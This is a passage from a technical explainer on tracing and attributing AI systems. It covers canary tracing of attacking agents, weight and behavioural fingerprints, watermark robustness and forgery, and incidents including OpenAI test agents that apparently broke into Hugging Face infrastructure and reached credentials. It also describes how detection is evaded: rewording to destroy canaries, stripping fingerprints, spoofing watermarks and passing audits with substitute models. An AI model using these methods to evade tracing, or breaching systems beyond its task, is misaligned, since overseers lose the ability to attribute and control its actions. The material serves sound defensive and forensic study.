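Suppose the insurer establishes that the intruder is DeepSeek V4-Flash running in Hermes Agent. Hermes Agent is open-source software, and anyone can buy access to DeepSeek's models, so this finding doesn't identify the operator. A more accurate signature wouldn't help, because the model has the same signature whichever customer uses it.

Whoever hosts the model, however, knows which account sent each request. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to find the right account. The defender places a distinctive signal, which they call a *canary*, in something the agent will read. When the agent passes the text to its model, the canary ends up in the provider's logs:

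1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants the canary and notes when the agent reads it.
2. It asks the provider to search the model inputs from a short period around that time.
3. The provider finds the sessions that contain the canary and looks up their accounts.
4. It warns or suspends the account holder, or passes the details on for a legal investigation.

The simplest canary is a random code, such as a made-up claim number in a file. In the experiments, a search found every code that reached the model unchanged. But an operator who suspects a trap can have another program reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys the code.

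Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested canaries made from a combination of ordinary properties, such as a page's layout, purpose and style. The authority secretly picks five properties from a list of about 30 and works them into the material. The provider then looks for sessions with at least three or four of the five, depending on the setting. In simulated hacking tasks, this method found 96.4% of marked sessions and wrongly matched 3.6% of unmarked ones. Simple rewording lowered the detection rate only to 92.9%.

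When an attacker knew the whole list and replaced every property it recognised, detection fell to 71.4% in the hacking tasks and from 96.4% to 19.2% in conversations. Such rewriting can also hamper the attacker. In separate runs with six properties, it cut the agent's success rate on hacking tasks from 39% to 17%.

Even a false-match rate of 3.6% would produce many false matches. If 10,000 innocent sessions were active during the search period, about 360 would match, assuming the rate held for the provider's ordinary traffic. The rate is uncertain because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. For conversations, a stricter test that required six of nine properties to match reduced the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 sessions in 10,000, but found only 79% of the marked sessions. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a list for the provider to review, and it would be reckless to suspend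 every account on it. A random code avoids this problem because an unrelated session is extremely unlikely to contain it.

The method requires the provider to log what customers send, link the logs to accounts, search them on request and avoid tipping off the operator. The operator doesn't have to cooperate, but the agent must read the planted material. If the attacker runs an open model on its own hardware, there are no provider logs to search.

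Recognising the model could help the authority decide which provider to approach first. This would work best for a model that only one company serves, since many hosts may offer the same open model.

### How investigators identified real attackers

Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek in Hermes Agent to look for and attack vulnerable servers. When the hacker sent a command over Telegram, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which exposed configuration files, access keys, target lists and the agent's session logs. Unit 42 identified the model and the harness from these files, without needing a signature.

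The hacker's identity came from other evidence. Unit 42 places the hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, based on activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the hacker maintained a tool for collecting news of vulnerabilities. OpenAI's safety systems had disabled an account that the company believes is linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings.

The same files show why a model's name is a poor way to track an attacker. The hacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models, and had tried Claude Code. DeepSeek's autonomous attacks all failed. The confirmed damage, including the theft of data from three organisations, came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand. A perfect test of the agent's requests would have identified DeepSeek but missed these manual attacks.

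The hacker reached Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through a third-party proxy, so a canary search at Anthropic or OpenAI might have led to the proxy's account. The investigators would then have needed the proxy's records as well.

Sometimes investigators' only evidence is the attacker's own statement. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attacker who said during negotiations that the attack had used frontier AI models. An attacker may have reasons to exaggerate, so such a statement is weaker evidence than session logs.

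The victim of an attack may not be able to identify the model behind it without outside help. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and gained access to internal datasets and credentials. The company could reconstruct the attack in detail, but according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it had not determined which model was responsible, or even whether the attacker used a hosted model or an open one.

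The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking abilities and was investigating what had happened during the tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI discovered that its agents were behind the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Chocron and colleagues likewise conclude that the source was identified only when the two companies' investigations connected, since Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the attack traffic to OpenAI.

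A fingerprint would probably not have helped Hugging Face either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that several models were involved, and that the main one was a research model used only inside OpenAI. Nobody outside the company could have had a profile of that model, and a classifier without a "none of these" option would have named a different model, quite possibly a related one.

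This is also a rare case in which identifying the model would have identified the operator, because only OpenAI was running it. OpenAI might have made the connection sooner if it had given investigators a profile of the model, or searched its test logs for a code that the agents had picked up at Hugging Face.

### Recognising a stolen model

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, a model the French company Mistral offered only through its endpoint. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He described the leaked copy as quantised and watermarked, and said Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

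The resemblance was a good reason to suspect a leak, but it couldn't prove that anyone had copied the weights, because a different model trained on Mistral Medium's answers might have sounded similar. To establish a leak, Mistral would have to show that the suspect model's weights came from its own.

The leaked model was built on Llama 2, which anyone could download and train further, so a test that only detected a relationship to Llama 2 would also implicate many legitimate models. Mistral would need evidence of something its own training had added. It would also have to compare the file with the right version, because the leaked model was old and Mistral's current endpoint might not match it.

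Since the weights were public, the most direct test was to compare them with Mistral's archived copy. Quantisation rounds the weights, but Mistral could have rounded its own copy in the same way and checked whether the numbers agreed. Close agreement throughout the file would be very hard to explain without copying. Outsiders had no archived copy, so they could compare only the two models' answers.

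If the thief had instead put the model behind an endpoint, Mistral could not have inspected the weights. A secret-response mark would work best in that case, because it would distinguish Mistral's version from Llama 2, and a model trained on Mistral's ordinary answers would be unlikely to learn the secret replies. The mark would have to survive quantisation and any further training by the thief. The ranking signature used for testing leaked weights is too strict for this, since quantisation alone can change it completely.

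Mistral would also want to know who had leaked the model. The scheme by Nasery and colleagues, which marks each customer's copy differently, could point to the customer whose copy was leaked. Mensch didn't explain in his post what kind of watermark the leaked model had, or whether Mistral had used it to find the source. Even a mark unique to one customer would not identify the employee, so Mistral would have needed the customer's records of who had access to the file.

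## Whether a signature survives modification and removal

The leaked Mistral model was a quantised copy, so its weights no longer exactly matched the originals. Mistral's chief executive still called it Mistral's model, and few people would disagree. Heavier changes make it harder to say whether a model is still the same one, and the answer depends on who is asking. If a host fine-tunes an assessor, it is no longer the component the insurer approved, but the developer can still call it its own model.

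In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) define one model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters, and therefore its behaviour. This definition suits the developer. The paper doesn't specify what portion counts as substantial. Fine-tuned and quantised copies clearly qualify, and a new system prompt changes no weights. A merged model, which combines the weights of several models, can derive from all of them.

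Distilled models are harder to classify. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started with the weights of a small Qwen model, and DeepSeek trained it on text generated by its own R1 model. By this definition it derives from Qwen and not from R1, even if it learned many of R1's habits. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) defines theft more broadly to include training a new model on the victim's outputs, which a test for inherited weights can't detect.

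Survival also depends on whether anyone is trying to hide the source. A company that fine-tunes a model on medical questions changes its signature only by accident, whereas a thief will look for the change that damages the signature most. Survival rates measured on models modified for ordinary purposes therefore probably overstate how often a signature would survive a thief's changes.

### What stays the same in the weights

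A checker with white-box access to both models can compare their weights directly. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers, which defines a direction in a space with billions of dimensions. They found that this direction hardly changes during further training. They compared models by the cosine between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Descendants of Meta's LLaMA-7B stayed close to its direction, while independently trained models had a cosine of almost zero with it.

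In another experiment, deliberately training a model away from its original direction quickly degraded its performance. But some changes to the weights alter the direction without affecting the outputs, because different sets of weights can perform the same computation.

The attention layers are a good example. In these layers, the model calculates how much each token should draw on every other token. It multiplies one token's vector *x* by a matrix *Q* to get a *query*, and another token's vector *y* by a matrix *K* to get a *key*. The score for the pair is the dot product of the query and the key:

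score = (*xQ*)(*yK*)ᵀ = *x*(*QK*ᵀ)*y*ᵀ

The superscript ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The score depends on *Q* and *K* only through the product *QK*ᵀ. Now multiply both matrices by the same orthogonal matrix *R*, which rotates vectors without changing their lengths. For such a matrix, *RR*ᵀ is the identity, which leaves everything it multiplies unchanged, so

(*QR*)(*KR*)ᵀ = *QRR*ᵀ*K*ᵀ = *QK*ᵀ

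For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a score of 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the score is still 2 + 3 = 5. Yet the old and new queries are at right angles, so comparing them directly would show no similarity.

A lineage test should therefore compare the product rather than the separate matrices. Zeng and colleagues construct three such *invariant terms* from the attention layers and the feed-forward layers that follow them. They include the token vectors in the products, so reordering the entries of these vectors doesn't change the terms either.

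Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, measured how much this helps. They reordered the internal units of a copy of Llama 2 7B, which left its behaviour unchanged. The cosine similarity between the copy's raw weights and the original's fell to 0.39, compared with 0.999 for Vicuna, an ordinary fine-tuned descendant. Their method, GhostSpec, multiplies attention weight matrices together and compares the *singular values* of the products. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. GhostSpec gave both models a similarity of 0.976. It can also align models with different numbers of layers, and gave 0.89 to a Llama descendant cut down to 1.3 billion parameters, which the raw comparison scored at zero.

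An owner may want to let others check a model's lineage without publishing the model's weights. Publishing the invariant terms would also reveal too much, including the size of the hidden state. HuRef therefore converts the terms into a picture of a dog, and models with the same base should get similar pictures. In a test with 72 people, 94.74% of answers about the pictures were correct. The owner can prove that it made the picture honestly by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. But the image generator sometimes produces similar dogs for unrelated models, so the numbers behind the pictures are better evidence.

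### Comparing internal representations

*REEF* (2024) compares what two models compute instead of their weights. The checker gives both models the same statements and records each model's internal vector for each statement. For each model, the checker then makes a table of how similar every pair of statements is. If *A* and *B* are the two tables, after centring the vectors around their average, the score is

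similarity = ⟨*A*, *B*⟩ / (‖*A*‖ ‖*B*‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the denominator scales the result so that identical patterns score 1. The score is called *centred kernel alignment*. Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves its table unchanged, and the two models' vectors don't need to be the same length.

In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), HuRef and REEF both identified the base model of all 48 derived models tested. With two kinds of secret-response mark, the models still gave 52.1% and 58.3% of the secret replies. An owner may need only a few of those replies, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

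REEF did worse when the candidates included close relatives of the true parent. In *Beyond QA Matching*, it ranked the right parent first for 15 of 22 models and in the top three for 21. This is accurate enough to identify the model family, but a developer accusing a rival of copying often has to show which model in that family the rival copied.

### LeaFBench

Researchers usually test their methods on models they choose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Shao and colleagues therefore built LeaFBench, a shared benchmark based on seven pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families, with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. It covers 13 techniques that people apply to a model after pretraining. Some change the weights, such as fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and distillation. Others change only how the model runs, such as system prompts, sampling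 settings and documents retrieved from a database.

This gives 149 versions of the models. The benchmark compares each with 13 possible sources, for 1,937 comparisons. The table shows results for eight methods. AUC is the chance that a true derivative scores higher than an unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many derivatives a method finds when its threshold allows 1% false matches.

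| Method | What it examines | AUC | Derivatives found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Spread of the attention weights in each layer | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Invariant products of weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal vectors | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | How the model would adjust its weights | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Replies to specially optimised prompts | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| MET | Distribution of replies | 0.654 | 35.6% |
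| LLMmap | Replies to chosen questions | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| SEF | Average meaning of replies | 0.581 | 28.2% |

The first four methods need white-box access, and the last four are black-box. PDF and HuRef each kept an AUC of at least 0.98 under every change to the weights. The black-box methods did little better than chance on fine-tuned models (0.505 to 0.619) and distilled ones (0.515 to 0.567). System prompts and other changes that leave the weights alone reduced performance less.

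MET's AUC of 0.505 on fine-tuned models means that it can hardly tell them from unrelated ones. That is a failure for an owner looking for copies, but MET was designed to detect fine-tuning, which the insurer would also want. LLMmap's low score is also less surprising than it seems, because it was originally designed to identify a model from a list of known versions, whereas LeaFBench tests whether it can recognise a family resemblance.

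The methods also differ in which source models they work on. TRAP's AUC was 0.889 when the source was the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, and 0.504 when it was the base version. Shao and colleagues think base models give weaker signals because their replies are more varied. A developer that publishes only a base model may therefore have little chance of using these methods to recognise a descendant through an endpoint.

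### A black-box method that did better

LeaFBench doesn't include LLMPrint, a method designed to survive ordinary changes to a model (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*). The model's owner picks two random words and searches for a prompt that makes the model slightly more likely to start its reply with one than the other. The preference must be slight so that unrelated models are unlikely to share it. The prompt must also make all other first words unlikely, or a small change to the model could make another word more likely than both.

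The owner records one preference for each of about 300 such prompts, then sends the same prompts to a suspect model and counts how many preferences match. Some preferences of unrelated models will match by chance, so the owner measures several models known to be unrelated and sets the threshold well above their average.

Earlier, the insurer used inputs near a decision boundary to detect tampering, because even a small change might flip the answer. LLMPrint's prompts are near a boundary too, but the owner tolerates some flips as long as enough of the 300 preferences agree.

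Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models, 463 variants with further training and 230 quantised ones. Using only the text of the replies, it found 86.7% to 96.1% of each base model's further-trained derivatives and 81.2% to 98.4% of its quantised ones. It falsely matched at most 1.5% of unrelated variants. Among further-trained variants of Llama 3 8B, LLMPrint found 94.4% with no false matches, while TRAP found 59.6% and falsely matched half of the unrelated models.

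The check takes 14 seconds with access to output probabilities and 28 minutes without it, and accuracy is similar. Preparing the 300 prompts took about 60 hours on one graphics processor.

Most of the derivatives that LLMPrint missed had lost much of their general ability. The further-trained variants of Mistral 7B that it missed, for instance, scored about 20% lower than the original on standard benchmarks. Hu and colleagues therefore attribute the misses to the damaged models rather than the fingerprint. This is reasonable if the owner only cares about copies that compete with its product. But a specialised model can be valuable even if it is bad at general knowledge, and it would still contain the owner's weights.

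### Simple methods and easy tests

High detection rates may also mean that the test was easy. Godinot and colleagues examined this for image classifiers by comparing published fingerprints with a very simple method. A model's owner collects images that the model labels wrongly and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. Good classifiers mostly give the same correct answers, so shared mistakes are better evidence of a common origin.

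To see why this works, suppose two unrelated models are each right on 90% of images and disagree on 15%. A random image then has a 15% chance of revealing a difference. The second model is wrong on only 10% of images, so at most 10 of those 15 percentage points can come from images that the first model gets right. At least five must come from the 10% of images that the first model gets wrong. The models therefore disagree on at least half of those images, so each one is over three times as likely as a random image to reveal a difference.

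Most published fingerprints did no better than this baseline. With 100 queries and a false-match rate of 5%, the baseline detected every exact, quantised and fine-tuned copy, and 91% of pruned ones. Several more complicated methods also detected every copy of the first three kinds. Even using randomly chosen images as queries detected all the exact and fine-tuned copies and 93% of the quantised ones, so a perfect score on these tasks is weak evidence that a fingerprinting method is good.

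Models trained on the victim's outputs were much harder to detect. When the thief had used only the victim's labels, the simple baseline found 46% of copies and the best method 59%. Godinot and colleagues didn't test language models, so these rates don't apply to them. But anyone judging a fingerprint for language models should still ask for a simple baseline and some difficult cases.

### Two accusations of copying

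Outsiders accused the Stanford students behind Llama3-V of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 after comparing how the two models behaved. The students admitted the copying, so nobody had to decide how much similarity would have been enough to prove it.

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE did not end that way. In July 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They suspected *upcycling*, in which a developer copies parts of an existing model to make a larger one and then continues training it. Their evidence came from PDF, the method at the top of the LeaFBench table, which measures how widely the attention weights are spread in each layer and compares how this spread changes from first layer to last. The pattern was very similar in the two models.

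Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim. It said that it had not produced Pangu by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Shao and colleagues later described the claim, without naming Pangu, as a suggestion that the model "may have been developed based on Qwen-2.5".

A high similarity between Pangu and Qwen could mean either that Pangu contains weights from Qwen or that the two models were trained separately and developed similar patterns, perhaps because their developers made similar design choices. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how often the method produces false matches, especially for independently trained models with similar designs.

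A REEF score can be misleading unless the reader knows how unrelated models score against the same reference model. When Wang, Ma and colleagues compared other models with Mistral 7B, related models scored between 0.85 and 0.89, but the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B scored 0.83. With Llama 2 7B as the reference, the two unrelated models scored 0.25 and 0.27. A score of 0.83 would therefore be strong evidence of a relationship with Llama 2 7B, but almost no evidence of one with Mistral 7B.

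PDF's results on LeaFBench give Yoon and colleagues some support, but the 1,937 comparisons involve only seven pretrained models, which make 21 distinct pairs. Descendants of one model share much of its pattern, so testing more of them reveals little about chance similarity. Even if none of 21 independent pairs matched falsely, the true false-match rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. The benchmark also contains no model built like Pangu, a *mixture of experts* that uses only some of its parts for each token. *AWM*, a paper on a newer weight-based method, lists upcycling among the changes that make lineage hard to identify reliably.

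PDF's lowest score was 0.877, for TinyLlama, whose developers used Llama 2's design but trained their own weights. The published score doesn't show whether PDF failed to distinguish the two models, but Huawei's critics would have to rule out this kind of error.

Searching many models for a match makes a false match more likely. If someone compares a new model with 50 older ones, and each comparison independently has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 39%. The comparison with Qwen is therefore more convincing if the investigators chose Qwen before they looked at the scores.

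Shao and colleagues cite a second method, MDIR, in connection with the claim. It looks for the exact transformation that would turn one model's weights into the other's, and calculates how likely such a close fit would be by chance. This is the right test if the calculation accurately describes how independently trained models differ. Huawei could help settle the matter by letting an independent examiner see its training logs and early checkpoints, since a model trained from scratch would start from random weights.

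### Deliberate removal

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten black-box schemes, most of which use secret-response marks, against a capable host trying to defeat the signature. The host has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the owner's secret prompts. Neither LeaFBench nor LLMPrint's main experiment covers a deliberate attack by a capable host.

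For eight of the ten schemes, none of the owner's test prompts gave a positive result. The ninth failed on 94% of the prompts, and the tenth, an early version of the semantically conditioned watermark, failed on 65%. The paper's abstract overstates these results as a complete bypass of all ten. The failures include instructional fingerprinting and the scalable scheme with 24,576 pairs, which Nasery had helped develop.

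The researchers measured the loss of usefulness on four benchmarks covering instruction following, school mathematics, science and general knowledge, and describe it as minimal. The loss depends on how the owner checks the replies. In their example, a host could defeat the strictest check without making the model less useful. Under a more lenient check, the host had to either let some prompts succeed or accept a larger loss, although a stronger attack then recovered most of the lost usefulness.

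Seven of the schemes share a weakness because they rely on the model repeating a memorised reply word for word. A hostile host controls everything the endpoint returns, so it can alter that reply. More training can make the model remember the reply better, but doesn't prevent the host from changing it.

A signature that partly fails can still give the owner useful evidence if the owner tests enough prompts. In the ninth scheme, 6% of prompts still worked. If prompts succeed or fail independently, an owner testing ten would get three or more matches only about 2% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the owner would expect about 60 matches, compared with about ten from an unrelated model that had a 1% chance of matching each prompt.

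Hu and colleagues also tested LLMPrint against deliberate evasion. Nearly all copies remained detectable when the host knew only the general method, but a host that knew the exact prompts and word pairs could escape detection entirely. As with secret-response marks, each check gives the host some of the information it would need to evade detection.

A host can't evade a weight-based test by controlling what its endpoint returns, but the owner needs the weight file to run the test. Invariant terms protect against the rearrangements their designers thought of. Zeng and colleagues' experiment suggests that moving the weights further from the original damages the model, but it tested one training method, and another might do less damage.

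### Rewording a watermarked text

Text watermarks are easier to damage, because anyone who has the text can edit it. In the green-list scheme, the previous token determines which tokens are green, so the mark on a token survives only if that token and the one before it are both unchanged. If an editor replaces three tokens in ten at random, about half of the neighbouring pairs remain intact (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

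The insurer's 200-token letter had 65% green tokens and a z-score of 4.24. After this edit, about 57% would be green and the score would fall to 2.1, which unmarked text reaches about 2% of the time. The insurer would need about 740 tokens of equally edited text to reach the threshold of 4. Light rewording therefore weakens the mark without erasing it, and the mark can still be detectable in documents much longer than this letter.

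Rewording affects fingerprints too. Shao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second model's paraphrases effectively hid the identity of the first from black-box tests. Sun and colleagues still recognised the source of more than 90% of reworded responses, but they had trained their classifier on reworded text. An investigator who has only the models' original answers for comparison would probably do worse.

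### Can any watermark resist removal?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can be *strong*, meaning that nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without a noticeable loss of quality. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. *Marked texts are rare.* A detector with few false matches must treat most good answers to a prompt as unmarked.
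2. *The attacker can judge quality.* Given an altered answer, the attacker can tell whether it is still as good as the original.
3. *Small changes often preserve quality.* The attacker has a reasonable chance of altering part of an answer without making it worse.
4. *Small changes can lead anywhere.* A manageable number of them can turn one good answer into practically any other.

If the second, third and fourth premises hold, an attacker who keeps making small changes and rejects the harmful ones will end up with something close to a random good answer. The first premise implies that this answer is probably unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key or need to know which watermark the owner used.

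The first premise is hard to deny, because a watermark that matches many ordinary texts would be useless. The second is more doubtful for specialised work. Someone rewording the insurer's letter might not notice that a small change had altered what the policy covers. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues reply that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and that better AI models will make it easier still.

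The fourth premise can fail if the prompt allows only a few good answers that differ greatly from one another. But such a prompt also leaves little room for a watermark, which needs a choice of words at many positions, so a defender can't avoid the argument just by choosing tasks with fewer good answers.

The conclusion concerns only determined attackers, and Zhang, Edelman and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks can be useful. Removal takes effort and may introduce errors that the attacker must check for. A host that has stolen a model would defeat the purpose of the theft by having another model reword every answer, if that second model had to be equally good. Nasery and colleagues therefore exclude that option from their tests.

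Many people who copy a model won't try to remove its signature. If 80 of 100 leave it alone, and the owner's test detects 90% of unmodified copies, the test will catch 72 of them even if the other 20 people always escape. A negative result is much less informative than a positive one, because the test would find no signature for either an innocent host or a careful thief.

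## Whether a signature can be forged

Removing a signature hides the model behind the evidence. Forging one makes the evidence point to a model that didn't produce it, so even a positive result can mislead. Who suffers depends on the kind of forgery:

- Someone makes an output look like another model's, and that model's owner gets the blame.
- A host passes off a weak model as a strong one and cheats the customer.
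- A developer falsely claims to own a model that someone else trained independently, and accuses its real developer of theft.

Each forgery relies on an assumption the verifier makes. When the insurer finds a watermark in a letter, it assumes the marked model wrote what the letter now says. When it audits the assessor's endpoint, it assumes the host answers test questions the same way as real claims. A judge who sees a model give an accuser's secret replies assumes the accuser had trained those replies into its own model.

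### Passing an audit with a cheaper model

An audit shows how an endpoint answers the auditor's questions, but the insurer wants to know whether the assessor decides real claims as the approved model would. If the questions are few, simple and public, passing the audit doesn't establish this, because a cheating host only has to get those questions right. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a provider can make a weaker model pass several representative audits. A broader test is harder to cheat because a cheap model is unlikely to match a much better one on every possible question, and if it did, the substitution would do the customer little harm.

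The insurer can keep its questions secret, but then nobody else can check the audit, and the host still sees some of them in every round. It could instead publish its method, reveal the questions after each audit and write new ones for the next. New questions need new reference answers, so the insurer has to pay the trusted endpoint as well as the suspect one. Rewording the questions is not enough if they are still of the same narrow kind. Past claims would probably work better as questions, since the host can't easily tell them from real work.

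Larger samples also help, as they do with images near a decision boundary. If a substitute model makes clear errors on 1% of claims, the insurer would need to run about 460 randomly chosen past claims to have a 99% chance of seeing one. Each claim costs money to run, and the insurer needs to know the right decision for every one.

### Changing the meaning and keeping the mark

Suppose the insurer sends a claimant a 400-token letter that says "Your policy does not cover this damage." The writer model's watermark has made 65% of the tokens green, for a z-score of 6. If someone deletes the word "not", the score falls to about 5.9 at worst, because the deletion affects only that token and the one after it. The letter now says the policy covers the damage, and the watermark test still attributes it to the writer model.

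A forger can edit a model's watermarked text and leave enough of the watermark for the result to still be attributed to that model. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) calls this *piggyback spoofing* and points out that a more robust watermark makes it easier, because the forger can change more of the text before the watermark disappears.

Robustness and integrity conflict because a robust test must accept any text that is close to a marked one, while an integrity test must reject any text that differs from the original at all, so no single yes-or-no test can do both. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" reverses a decision, while replacing 50 words with synonyms might leave it intact.

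Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, tested whether four existing watermarks could be used to detect altered text. They set each test to raise a false alarm on 1% of intact texts. No watermark detected more than 23.1% of the alterations in any test. The watermark that depends on the meaning of the preceding text, which was designed to survive rewording, detected none in six of eight tests.

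A forger may not need to change the text, because an ordinary watermark carries no information about the prompt. *Let Watermarks Speak* (Bai, 2024) gives the example of someone asking a chatbot how to cook a steak and being told to sear it in a hot pan and finish it in the oven. The forger then presents this as the chatbot's answer to a question about what to do with a dead pet. The watermark is still genuine, since the model wrote every word of the answer.

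### Two marks in one text

One defence against forgery is to use two marks, a robust watermark to show where the text came from and a cryptographic signature to show that nobody has changed it. Bileve, a scheme that does this, signs the first part of the text and hides the signature's bits in the tokens that follow. If someone changes the signed part, the signature no longer matches, but the robust watermark can still identify the source.

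When Feng and colleagues ran Bileve on a small Llama model, the signature failed on 91.1% of unedited texts because Bileve signs the sequence of tokens, not the words a reader sees. A model might write "unable" as two tokens, "un" and "able", while the checker's software reads it as one. When the checker used the stored tokens, every text passed. Bileve also signed only the first 44 tokens and left the next 512, which carried the signature, unprotected. Hiding exact bits in the text also made it much less natural. The text's *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely the wording is according to another model, was 62.2, compared with 10.3 for Feng and colleagues' own method.

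Cocktail replaces the cryptographic signature with a second, fragile watermark. Both watermarks influence the choice of every token but use different keys. The robust mark's pattern depends only on the previous token, so an edit damages it in one place, while the fragile mark's pattern depends on all the preceding text, so an edit damages it from that point on. The software calculates both patterns from a standardised version of the text, which ignores invisible characters, extra spaces and differences between letters that look the same to people but not to a computer.

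The checker tests the robust mark first. If it is missing, the text counts as unmarked. If only the fragile mark is missing, the text counts as altered, and if both are present, it counts as intact. In tests on two models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, this method caught between 89.5% and 100% of alterations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The two marks have to share the same word choices. Giving the robust mark a larger share raised its detection rate after paraphrasing from 82.0% to 92.4% in one set of texts, but lowered the detection of reversed sentiment from 99.4% to 97.2%.

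The method might find a deleted "not" harder to detect than the edits in these tests. The lightest random edit replaced 5% of the tokens, or 15 in a text of 300. On average, the first of those changes would fall around the 19th token, so almost all the text would lose its fragile mark. If someone deleted just one word ten tokens from the end, only those last tokens would lose it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest checking the end of the text separately. They also warn that someone without the keys may be able to imitate a robust watermark in new text, though they expect the fragile mark to be much harder to imitate.

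### Accepting an edit but recovering the original

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) avoids the conflict by changing the definition of forgery. Watermark designers usually promise that someone who knows nothing about the key won't produce a marked text by accident, but this doesn't cover a forger who has studied marked texts. The paper requires that even such a forger can't produce a text that passes the test unless it is close to a genuine output the forger has seen.

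Under this definition, the letter without "not" may still pass because it is close to the insurer's letter. A second requirement is therefore that the checker can recover the original passage from the edited one. The insurer could then compare the two versions and show what the claimant changed. A person would still judge whether the change affects the meaning, which seems right, since counting changed words can't determine that.

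The construction uses *robust signatures*. A robust signature remains valid if the signed message changes slightly, but nobody can efficiently forge one for a message far from all signed ones. In one version, anyone can check a text with a public key but can't use that key to mark a new text. The proofs cover substitutions, such as changing 1,400 to 4,100, but not deletions, so the method doesn't yet guarantee that the insurer could recover its missing "not".

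Bai's approach can also detect a reply presented with the wrong prompt. The software computes a hash of the prompt and hides its bits in the reply with a robust watermark. It then hashes each new stretch of the reply and hides those bits in the next stretch. A checker can hash the claimed prompt and compare the result with the hidden hash. If a later stretch doesn't match the hash hidden in the one after it, the mismatch shows roughly where someone edited the text. As with the fragile mark, the last stretch is the weak point, because no later text carries its hash.

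### False claims to own a model

Suppose a rival accuses the assessor's developer of theft. The rival shows a judge ten strange questions and the replies it says it trained into its own model, and the assessor gives the same replies. This would be strong evidence if the rival had chosen the replies in advance, but the rival could have queried the assessor and copied its replies. In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues make a similar objection to fingerprints that nobody trained into the model. Anyone who can query the model can extract such a fingerprint and claim to be the owner.

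A *timestamped commitment* blocks this trick. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it fixes its contents without revealing them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe the procedure:

1. Before any dispute, the owner prepares its test questions and the expected replies.
2. It computes a commitment to its name, its model, the questions and the replies.
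3. It posts the commitment somewhere that reliably records the date, such as a public bulletin board.
4. In a dispute, it opens the commitment. The judge checks that the contents match it and that both the owner's model and the suspect model give enough of the expected replies.
5. If the suspect's developer has a commitment too, the judge checks whose is older.

If the assessor's developer committed to its model before releasing it, a rival who copied replies from the released model would have a later commitment date and lose. The procedure would not protect an honest developer that never made a commitment, because that developer would have no date to show.

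### Evidence prepared in advance

A date proves when the evidence existed, but not how the accuser made it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues show that a dishonest accuser can prepare evidence that will match models nobody has trained yet. *FIT-Print* (2025) calls this a *false claim attack*. The accuser registers its test samples early, then claims to own models that other developers register later.

A signature can be forged because independently trained models often make the same mistakes. A slight change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and other classifiers often mislabel the same altered image. An honest owner looks for inputs that only its own model and copies of it will label in the expected way, but a dishonest accuser can choose inputs that almost every model will mislabel, and commit to them before the victim's model exists.

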